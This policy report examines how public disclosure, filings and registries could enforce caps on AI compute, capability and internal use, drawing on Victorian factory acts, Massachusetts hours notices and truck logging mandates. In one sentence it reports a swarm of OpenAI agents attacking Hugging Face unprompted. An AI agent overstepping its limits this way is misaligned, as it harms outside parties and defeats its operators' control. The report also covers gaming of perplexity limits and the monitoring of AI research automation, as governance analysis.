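# Public reporting and registries as enforcement tools for AI compute and deployment limits

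## Limits on AI compute and use, and the case for enforcing them by disclosure

A limit on AI compute or use is a rule about how much computing a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may do, what the computing may be for, or when the developer may run or release a model. Enforcing such a rule by disclosure means requiring developers to report what they have done, in a public notice, a filing with an authority or an entry in an official registry, so that others can check the report against the rule. Legislators have imposed duties of this kind on employers, polluters and banks. Disclosure is attractive for AI because outsiders can see so little of what developers do. A data centre used for a forbidden training run is the same sort of building, with the same chips, as one used to answer customers' questions. How to enforce limits became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of leading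 American AI companies began to call for slower development.

### Compute and chip time

Compute is the work that AI chips do. Engineers count it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's operations per second are the car's speed.

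Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and according to the same article, cumulative inference compute can exceed training compute by up to several orders of magnitude. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before the public can use it. It is technically inference, but the users may be the developer's own researchers, who use the new model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

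Laws state their training thresholds in FLOP, whereas the operator of a data centre thinks in chip time. The unit there is the GPU-hour: one AI chip available for one hour, busy or idle. To convert one into the other, take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Assume that each chip gets through about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick. Then:

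- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million GPU-hours
- 69 million ÷ 100,000 chips = about 694 hours, or 29 days

On 10,000 chips the same run would take over nine months. The chip time needed also depends on how efficiently the software uses the hardware. At 3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the run's total rises to about 93 million GPU-hours. An inspector with a perfect log of chip time could therefore only estimate the FLOP, and the developer would know the efficiency better than the inspector.

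Another difficulty is deciding what counts towards the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

### The kinds of limit

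A training ceiling would forbid any run above a stated number of FLOP. Existing thresholds are milder. They identify the models whose developers must provide reports and evaluations, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them only as that kind of filter. A fixed ceiling would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what would have required 16 times as much compute at the start.

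Another kind of cap limits the share of compute a developer spends on capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, as distinct from serving customers or safety work without that effect. The most concrete proposal of this type is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. In its hypothetical example, a developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent disaster, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. A share cap requires a compute-use report, a periodic statement of how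 a developer divided its GPU-hours among uses.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) define an X-month lag as a rule that AI research may use only models at least X months old, or models no more capable than those. Their "freeze" sets a capability level above which developers may not use models for AI research at all. Either rule can cover internal use alone or public release as well. They consider share caps about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Ideally they would have both, because the cap takes effect immediately and the lag has longer-term and structural benefits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a delay to public release alone as pacing, because the developer's models keep improving in private, though such a delay may leave foreign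 competitors with fewer new models to learn from.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than the inputs used to train it. Once a model has certain capabilities, its developer may not train it further or deploy it without safeguards that match them. Someone has to choose a test for those capabilities that gives consistent results across companies.

An operating-hour limit would govern when, or for how many hours, machines or people may work. No one in AI policy appears to seriously advocate one, so the idea should be tested against the experience of other industries. One weakness is that a developer could offset the limit by using more chips. If the 100,000 chips in the example above could run only 12 hours a day, the training run would take 58 days instead of 29, but a developer with 200,000 chips would still finish in 29. The limit would be effective only if someone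 also knew, and perhaps limited, how many chips the developer had.

### The pacing debate of 2026

Most of these ideas are now called pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers build AI of a given capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar definition in August. The term is popular but imprecise, and in November the policy writer Anton Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what it meant operationally.

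The term entered general use with an open letter in July. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed it, according to Harsh Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or describe the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

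On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI plays a growing part in building its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He relied chiefly on the evaluators, rather than written reports, to check whether companies keep their pacing commitments.

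Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also agreed to take in evaluators. Others were less receptive, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few aligned companies would write the rules, protected by an antitrust waiver, and the Oxford scholar Sandra Wachter called the necessary cooperation between countries highly unrealistic.

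On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

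Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not give a figure for the first limit or a date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted.

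Objections came within hours. The most technical one, raised by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If the first splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second looks far closer to the limit even though it predicts no better. Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, since one can divide by characters instead of tokens. Differences in the test text are harder to remove. Pachocki himself listed that problem among the metric's weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*, along with the more serious problem that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing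 its perplexity.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observed that OpenAI's own perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. However, perplexity does reflect better pretraining algorithms, which a FLOP ceiling cannot, so some of the researchers thezvi quotes prefer it to compute as a measure. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to game a perplexity limit by worsening a model's score while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately worsening the score would be easy, but thought most other metrics would be even easier to game.

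Two more statements followed on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits against full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successor without people), and pacing. Under the proposal, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) details, a developer could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones for roughly 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. For the pacing element, Amodei considered both a limit on compute for capabilities work and a capability threshold, and preferred the threshold. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's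 *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports the same measures.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with proof that people can monitor the model. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

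Despite this activity, no binding cap on compute, capability or internal use appears to be in force in December 2026. Anthropic's waiting period and its postponement are its own decisions, which it can reverse. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary, as MercoPress reported in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The statutes mostly require disclosure, which is one reason to ask how far disclosure could help enforce a cap if one were adopted.

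### Posting, filing and registration

Disclosure covers three legal duties. Posting means displaying a statement where anyone affected can read it, such as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, which diners can understand without expertise. Filing means delivering a statement to an authority, which may keep it confidential. Neighbours never see an income tax return, for example, but the tax office compares it with what employers and banks have reported. A register is a maintained list of the persons, machines or products that a rule covers. Civil aircraft are registered and carry their registration marks on the outside, so an observer can identify an aircraft that has no mark or whose mark matches no entry. A register can therefore expose someone who has reported nothing, but only if an observer can see the machine, and AI chips are kept indoors.

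### The argument in five premises

The case for enforcing AI limits by public disclosure runs as follows.

1. The limit leaves a record: a breach produces some trace that a person could write down and check.
2. The report is true.
3. The report is complete, with nothing missing that it should cover.
4. Someone who learns of a breach can impose a cost on the developer.
5. Publicity adds something that confidential filing would not.

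If any of the first four fails, reporting does not enforce the limit, even if people learn from it. If only the last fails, the developer should still report, but privately to a regulator.

Some limits are easier to document than others. Limits on training compute are the easiest, because a developer can estimate the compute before the run and others can verify it afterwards. A cap on the share of compute used for a given purpose requires someone to judge what each experiment is for, and the same experiment may serve both safety and capability. A delay on internal use requires someone to set the date when a model counts as finished, then log who used it and for what.

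The truthfulness of developers' reports is already a concern. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published by thezvi, argues that nobody knows how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game, and that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for its real decisions. This is a critic's reading of two documents and not a charge of false reporting, but it shows how a developer can technically meet a reporting duty while telling the public little.

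Completeness may be the hardest condition to meet, because an auditor can check every line of a report and still miss a cluster that the report omits. Lifland argues that the basic way to get around almost any restriction on AI research is to do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay on internal deployment, so he thinks nearly all restrictions depend on an audited account of how chip time was used.

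The two proposals of November 30 differ on the consequences of a breach. Amodei would let a regulator block a dangerous model. UA.News found nothing in OpenAI's statement about the role of government or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a legal penalty, any consequences would have to come from customers, investors, employees or rivals, who would need to understand the report and care about it.

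Public reporting can help a company's competitors. OpenAI accepted a small disadvantage of this kind by publishing perplexity figures, which Pachocki conceded give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The strongest reason to agree with him is that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported. Confidential reports to a regulator would not solve this problem unless the regulator could vouch for everyone's compliance and the companies believed the regulator.

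## How posted hours exposed overwork in factories and trucks

The first laws on working hours were very hard to enforce because work leaves little trace once it is over. A cotton mill that ran until nine at night looked the same the next morning as one that had stopped at six. Legislators in Britain and Massachusetts eventually required employers to post the hours of work on the wall and to employ the people whom the law protected only during those hours. If an inspector found a woman at her loom outside the posted hours, that was evidence of a breach, and the inspector did not have to find out how long she had worked that day or that week.

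The schedule replaces a limit on how many hours someone may work with a limit on when they may work. Under a ten-hour daily limit, an inspector can prove a breach only by accounting for more than ten hours of work. If work is allowed only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., an inspector can see a breach at 6:01 p.m.

### The British Factory Acts

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* barred people under 18 from working in textile mills between 8.30 p.m. and 5.30 a.m. and limited them to 12 hours of work a day, with a lower limit for children under 13. Mills could therefore use young workers across a 15-hour span, though each could lawfully work at most 12 of those hours.

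Parliament appointed four inspectors, who soon found that they could enforce the ban on night work but not the limits on daily hours. *A History of Factory Legislation*, by B. L. Hutchins and A. Harrison, recounts how one of them, Leonard Horner, explained why to a parliamentary committee in 1840. Lit windows showed that a mill was running at night, and rival manufacturers had a reason to notice them. But a neighbour could not tell whether a child inside had worked too long during the day. Horner's hardest cases were the mills where children's working times changed from day to day.

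Some mill owners organized irregular hours through a "spurious relay system". They moved individual workers and their breaks around so that the full set was never in the room together, whereas ordinary relays are shifts in which one set of workers replaces another. An inspector who asked after a particular boy might be told that he was at dinner. The inspector might well disbelieve this, but to prove that the boy had worked 13 hours, he would have had to follow him from half past five in the morning. Law-abiding manufacturers petitioned Parliament for protection against competitors who used this system.

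The Act of 1844 adopted many of the inspectors' suggestions. It extended the 12-hour limit to women, counted the working day from when the first protected person started in the morning, and required all the women and young people to take their meals at the same time. The factory had to keep time by a public clock that the inspector approved, so the owner could not lengthen the day by adjusting his own clock. He also had to post a notice listing the starting and stopping times, the mealtimes, any lost time that workers were making up, and the names and addresses of the inspectors, to whom a worker could complain.

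The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* backed the notice with strong powers of inspection. An inspector could enter any part of a factory, by day or night, whenever anyone was at work there, and could question workers alone. Without the right of entry, the notice would have been of little use, because the workers best placed to compare it with the real hours depended on the owner for their jobs. Anyone who opened a factory also had a month to send the inspectors its address and the power of the steam engine or water wheel that drove its machines.

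However, the 15-hour span remained, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 made the mismatch worse. The table subtracts the hour and a half taken by meals from the span and compares the remaining time with the hours a woman or young person could lawfully work on a weekday.

| Act | Permitted span | Span less meals | Lawful work | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 15 hours | 13.5 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |
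| 1847 | 15 hours | 13.5 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1850 | 12 hours | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours | none |

Slack is the time an owner could overwork someone while the mill was lawfully open. Parliament more than doubled this slack by cutting the permitted working hours without shortening the window in which they could be worked. The Home Secretary then advised inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to believe that young people had worked beyond the limit, but relays concealed such overwork. The inspector for Scotland let relays spread. His English colleagues kept prosecuting, but local magistrates acquitted the owners.

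The Act of 1850 removed the slack by allowing women and young people to work only from 6 to 6 or from 7 to 7, with ten and a half hours of labour in between, according to The Peel Web, a history website. Parliament allowed an extra half-hour on weekdays in exchange for a limit that an inspector could check with a watch. In 1853 it extended the same hours to children. Hutchins and Harrison attribute both Acts to the discovery that nobody could enforce the limits without a definite working day.

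Many workers wanted Parliament to limit the hours a factory's engine could run, because they thought this was the only way to enforce the rules on working hours. If the engine stopped at six, nobody could work a power loom at seven, whatever the owner's records showed. Parliament never agreed, partly because such a rule would have openly limited the hours of adult men. The proposal is the closest Victorian equivalent of a limit on when AI chips may run.

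The Acts' records about individuals were easier to abuse than the notices of hours, because anyone with a clock could check a posted closing time, while checking a child's age certificate required knowing the child. Britain had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so inspectors relied on surgeons to certify that a child looked old enough to work. Older children would get certificates from the surgeon, and younger ones would use them to enter the mill. To stop this, the Manchester inspector advised surgeons to keep duplicates and compare them with the children at the machines.

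It is hard to tell how well employers obeyed. Horner told the committee of 1840 that the 12-hour limit was probably working in nine-tenths of the mills, but in October 1843 he reported a great deal of illegal overwork. In another report, which The Peel Web reproduces, he wrote that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, but that he had needed to prosecute many others and expected little improvement until Parliament amended the law.

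Detection did not always lead to a meaningful penalty. Magistrates readily reduced fines, and before 1844 it was often more profitable to overwork children and pay the fine than to obey the law. People in the Rochdale district called the customary fine the "sovereign remedy". Part of a list of prosecutions published by The National Archives shows the sums involved. Samuel Harris, who had a mill near Abergavenny, employed two young people and two children after 2 p.m. on a Saturday, a kind of breach that is immediately visible when working hours are fixed. The prosecutor withdrew the case when Harris paid £1 14s in costs. William Kirk of Burnley paid a £3 penalty for employing two young people without certificates, and the prosecutor dropped one summons against him because of the state of trade.

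Economic historians have argued over such records for decades. A. E. Peacock wrote in 1984 about what he called the successful prosecution of the early Acts, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure* (1985). Later research has not settled how fairly magistrates applied the law. Conviction counts are a poor measure of obedience in any case, because they rise both when employers break the law more often and when inspectors work harder.

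### The Massachusetts notices

In 1874, Massachusetts limited women and minors in factories to 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week. *Labor Legislation for Women*, a history of such laws in three American states, describes how legislators deliberately made the Act almost unenforceable with two amendments. One made an employer liable only if he broke the law "wilfully", and the other let him lengthen some days to make one day of the week shorter. An eleventh hour of work on a Tuesday was therefore not illegal in itself, and an inspector had to watch the mill every day of the week to find out whether the total passed 60 hours.

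The legislature removed the word "wilfully" in 1879. In 1880, largely at the request of the chief of the district police, it required employers to post the number of hours for each day. Inspectors treated any work beyond the posted hours as evidence of a violation, but the courts refused to. In one case, inspectors proved that women had been at their looms for 20 minutes beyond the printed timetable, with the looms running at working speed. The court dismissed the case because the evidence did not show that the women had been doing something the whole time. The police chief recommended a law under which anyone present while the machinery was moving would count as employed unless the employer proved otherwise, but the legislature never passed it.

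The wording of the notice also caused disputes. At first it gave only the number of hours, not the starting and stopping times, and mills in parts of the state started their machinery 10 to 17 minutes early. Employers said the machines needed time to reach full speed. Workers replied that two minutes was enough and that they had to be in their places when the wheels began to turn. Ten minutes a day, six days a week, adds up to an extra hour of work. In 1886 the legislature required employers to post the times at which machinery started and stopped. One inspector called this "worse than useless", because employers took it to mean that they had some time free for starting up. A year later the legislature changed "machinery" to "work", which ended the dispute.

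Exceptions also helped owners evade the limits. The law allowed overtime to make up for breakdowns, so an owner whose mill was running late could always claim a breakdown, and his employees did not contradict him for fear of losing their jobs. From 1887, owners could make up only stoppages of 30 minutes or more that they had reported to the police or the factory inspector. Some mills also ran for 11 hours with workers limited to ten, by staggering meal breaks and having each woman mind her neighbour's machine during them. The legislature banned that practice, also in 1887, and required a common mealtime for those who began work at the same hour. The courts later read "the same hour" so strictly that a five-minute difference in starting times could be enough to escape the rule.

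In 1890 the police chief told legislators that he had found enough evidence to convict a corporation under the ten-hour law only once since 1879. A Fall River newspaper answered that he had not tried, and that many local mills ran a quarter or half an hour over time nearly every day. Both explanations are plausible, because factory inspection was only one of the district police's duties for most of that time, and the courts had made each case difficult to win.

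In 1902, 22 years after the first notices, a Massachusetts statute made it an offence in itself to employ a woman or minor outside the posted hours. The state's Supreme Judicial Court traced the offence to this statute in *Commonwealth v. Riley* (1912), when it reviewed a conviction from the Davol Mills in Fall River. The charge was that two women were working at 12.55 p.m. on February 24, 1910, during the posted dinner hour of noon to 1 p.m. The trial court fined the superintendent, Richard Riley, $50.

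Nobody accused Riley of overworking anyone. The women worked less than 52 hours a week, according to the Portsmouth Herald's trial report, and the law allowed 56. The judges accepted that the state might find excessive hours harder to detect than work outside a stated schedule. Employers could choose any hours within the maximum, but then had to keep to them. The court admitted that the rule was close to the limit of what the Constitution allowed. In *Riley v. Massachusetts* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it as a way to stop employers from defeating the law by "artful practices".

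Riley's lawyers objected that the state had turned five harmless minutes into a crime. They were right that the minutes were harmless, and any rule of this kind will punish some harmless conduct. The burden is tolerable because employers set the hours and can avoid punishment by keeping to them. But if they could change the hours too easily, they could post a new notice whenever an inspector arrived. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 74*, which today applies to minors, bars employers from changing the notice without written consent after the week's work has begun. The UK Parliament set a stricter rule in 1937. Employers had to notify the inspector before changing the hours, and could change them only once in three months unless the inspector accepted a special reason.

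### Electronic logs in trucks

A fixed window suits a factory, where everyone can start and stop together. But a truck driver's day depends on traffic, weather and how quickly customers load the truck, so American rules have mainly limited daily and weekly hours and required breaks. According to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have got around these rules when money was at stake ever since federal limits began in the 1930s.

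In 2012 Congress ordered long-distance truckers to record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The mandate took partial effect in 2017 and full effect in 2019. It changed only the quality of the records, not the limits on hours, so it is an unusually clean test of whether better records change behaviour. The device also records the whole day, which an allowance requires. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

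Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that hope in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, using data from four million roadside inspections, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Drivers complied with the hours limits much more than before, but many also drove more aggressively, for example by speeding, to cover more miles in the hours they had left. The number of crashes may even have risen.

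A hypothetical driver paid by the mile used to drive for 11 hours at 60 miles an hour and record only 10 hours, so he covered 660 miles. Once the device limits him to 10 hours, he covers 600 miles and loses one-eleventh of his pay, which gives him an incentive to speed up to 66 miles an hour. Scott and colleagues explain the pattern as what criminologists call offence displacement, in which some people switch to another kind of misconduct when the authorities watch the first more closely.

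The finding on crashes is less certain than the finding on hours. The university's summary says only that the mandate may have contributed to an increase in crashes, and FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government cannot confirm whether the mandate has improved safety. The mandate also exempts trucks with engines from before 2000. Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate*, a logistics company's summary of the study, lists as an open question whether some carriers switched to older vehicles. If many did, compliance figures for trucks with the device would overstate compliance across the industry.

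If compliance did improve but safety did not, the mandate would have succeeded as enforcement but failed to deliver the benefit that justified the limits. One possible reason is that long hours cause fewer crashes than the department assumed, in which case even perfect records of hours could not have prevented many. Another is that drivers were better rested but speeding cancelled out the gain. In that case, regulators could record speed as well, or reduce the pressure to hurry. Recording hours also does not shorten the time drivers spend waiting at customers' premises. Karen Levy, who wrote a book on the surveillance of truckers, told Truckers News (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*) that many drivers regard these long waits and low pay as the industry's real problems.

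An AI developer required to run its machines for fewer hours would face a similar temptation. It could buy more chips or make up the lost time by cutting safety testing, which competes for the same machines. An accurate log of operating hours would show full compliance either way. Anyone proposing such a limit should therefore measure what it is meant to protect as well as the hours.

### A data centre that must stop at night

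A rule might require a data centre to be idle from 22:00 to 06:00. If an inspector reads the electricity meter at 02:00 and finds the chips drawing full power, that establishes a breach, much as the sighting at 12.55 did in Fall River. Occasional visits are enough to make cheating risky. If the operator runs the chips for one forbidden hour every night, a reading at a random moment in the eight idle hours has a one in eight chance of detecting the breach. After ten such readings on different nights, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%.

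If the data centre may run for any 16 hours of the day, a reading that shows it running at 02:00 doesn't prove a violation, because the operator may have planned to rest the chips in the afternoon. Proving a violation requires a record of the whole day with almost no gaps. If the centre runs for 17 hours and the log misses one of them, the log shows a lawful 16. If the limit applies to calendar days, the centre can also run from 08:00 one day to 16:00 the next, 32 hours without a break, while using only 16 hours of each day.

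The relay system has an equivalent in AI compute. A data center might have 90,000 chips, each allowed to run for any 16 hours a day. If the operator rests 30,000 at a time, in three eight-hour turns, the building always draws enough power for 60,000. It draws the same amount if the operator breaks the limit by running one set of 60,000 around the clock and leaving the rest off, so a power meter on the building would not show the violation.

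This difference is unimportant for chips, however, because the danger from AI depends on their combined work, and both patterns yield 1.44 million chip-hours a day. Victorian legislators cared which child worked the thirteenth hour because that child suffered for it, but a chip does not tire. A limit on AI should therefore apply to a whole site, or to everything the developer runs, rather than to the hours of each chip.

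Massachusetts offers a compromise between the strict night ban and the free allowance. The operator could choose its own eight idle hours, post them in advance and change them only after a waiting period. It could then stop when customer demand was lowest, and one reading in the posted hours would still expose a breach. The rule would have to define "idle", because cooling and storage equipment draw power even when the AI chips do no work. Without a definition, the old dispute about starting the machinery would return. The rule would also need a procedure for breakdowns. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 56* still lets employers of minors make up for a stoppage of at least 30 minutes if they file a written report within 48 hours.

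All of these rules become weaker when the work can move. Suppose a developer has a second data centre in a time zone 12 hours ahead, under the same night ban in local time. The second centre would be idle between 10:00 and 18:00 on the first centre's clock, so the two would never be idle together. The developer could save the state of a training run, copy it to the other site and carry on. Readings at either site would show full compliance, even though the run never stopped. If the developer had split its existing chips between the sites, it would still lose a third of its computing. If it had instead added a second site of equal size, it would do a third more computing than before the rule.

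Legislators could require every site to follow the same clock, as Parliament required factories to follow a public clock. If all sites had to be idle from 22:00 to 06:00 universal time, a reading that showed any site running during those hours would again prove a violation. But data centres in California would have to stop from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. in winter, while many of their customers were awake, and developers would object that the burden depended on where they happened to have built.

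The alternative is to add up hours across sites. Massachusetts faced this problem when women worked for two employers. Inspectors believed the legal maximum covered both jobs together, but a court disagreed, so in 1912 the legislature limited a woman's total hours in all factories to 54 a week. Each mill's notice could be accurate even when a woman was over the limit, so an inspector had to combine both mills' records. For AI, the regulator would have to combine the logs of every site a developer owns or rents, and an unregistered site would make the total too low.

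State borders were a greater obstacle for Massachusetts. Its manufacturers complained that mills elsewhere could run longer, although the state's labour statistics bureau found that Massachusetts mills produced as much per worker in 10 hours as their rivals did in 11 or more. Textile workers sent their secretary to campaign in neighbouring states, and Rhode Island passed a ten-hour law in 1885. By then competition was growing in the South, where an agreement among New England manufacturers would not apply. Massachusetts representatives tried for years, without success, to get a constitutional amendment to let Congress set hours nationally. Massachusetts investors later put money into southern cotton mills, and some of the state's manufacturers lost enthusiasm for a national rule. A country that imposed idle hours on its data centres would face the same problem if its developers could rent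 chips abroad.

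## Reporting how an AI developer spends its computing time

An inspector cannot prove from a single visit that a developer has exceeded a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. A weekly limit on working hours has the same problem if the law sets no closing time. The inspector needs to know how much chip time every capabilities experiment used over the whole accounting period, and how much everything else used, because the cap is a fraction of the total.

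*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, rates measuring how developers divide their compute as moderately to highly feasible. Developers probably already track this meticulously to control costs and to plan, since a pretraining run needs months of preparation and reserved hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon.

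*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is less encouraging, and concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. It notes, for example, that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The two assessments are compatible if existing records mostly track costs. To control costs, a developer has to know which team used which chips and for how long. Applying the cap also requires knowing what the team was trying to achieve, which developers have had little reason to record until now.

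### From a job log to a published share

In November 2026 Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), regular compute-use reports that an outside auditor checks. A week later Larsen and Dean described how a developer could produce one. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

The developer would start by keeping a database of every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible for the job. For research jobs, the developer would add the code and datasets. For inference jobs, it would add the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the developer stores no copy of the conversation.

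Each research entry would also link to the agent that started the work and to any jobs and AI agents that the work started. A researcher may now type one request and have an agent run a hundred experiments. The links let an auditor trace all hundred back to that request and classify them together.

Next, the developer would convert its chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and its choice of ratio can change the result. Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s, for a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It does all its capabilities research on the newer chips, and a 15% cap on that research allows it to use 6,000 of them. If it counts each newer chip as only two H100s, its total falls to 90,000, but the cap now allows 6,750 newer chips, which actually provide 16.9% of its compute. A newer chip may also have a bigger advantage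 in training than in inference, in which case no single ratio suits every job. Larsen and Dean propose that developers publish their ratios, so outsiders could at least compare them with the chips' specifications.

The developer would then classify each job, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as simple and inexpensive to calculate, but that figure is a total, and a share cap requires judging each job's purpose. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. Their definition mainly covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

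The remaining compute is idle, meaning that the chips are switched off, broken or waiting for work. The developer would estimate this amount and publish the whole allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also include an explanation of the method, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, an estimated error rate and a description of a random sample of the projects that the developer had classified as non-capabilities research.

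Larsen and Dean want developers to publish these figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California law requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect the penalties to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully to protect themselves. They admit that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

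A developer might also technically comply by having the work done elsewhere. For example, it could use a rival's publicly available model for its own research, and none of that chip time would appear in its log. Larsen and Dean propose requiring each developer to state explicitly that it does not do this, so a developer that did would be making a false statement.

People who read the published report would see little beyond the shares of computing time. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures, such as the split between training and inference, provide little information about compliance. The post calls for evidence of individual workloads, though it assumes the hardest case, in which one hostile state inspects another. VCAD meets part of this objection because the auditor could examine individual jobs in the log, but the public would still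 have to rely on the auditor.

### Two weeks of chip time

Larsen and Dean illustrate the report with two allocations, in which capabilities work takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it. Both figures include customer conversations that the developer later uses for training. Capabilities research alone takes 64% and 19%.

The table shows both allocations for a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which provide 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million GPU-hours over 14 days. In the allocation with pacing, the 1% for customer work used in training is the remainder after the other shares.

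| Use | Without pacing | Million GPU-hours | With pacing | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 | 51% | 17.1 |
| Customer work used in training | 2% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 21.5 | 19% | 6.4 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 | 7% | 2.4 |

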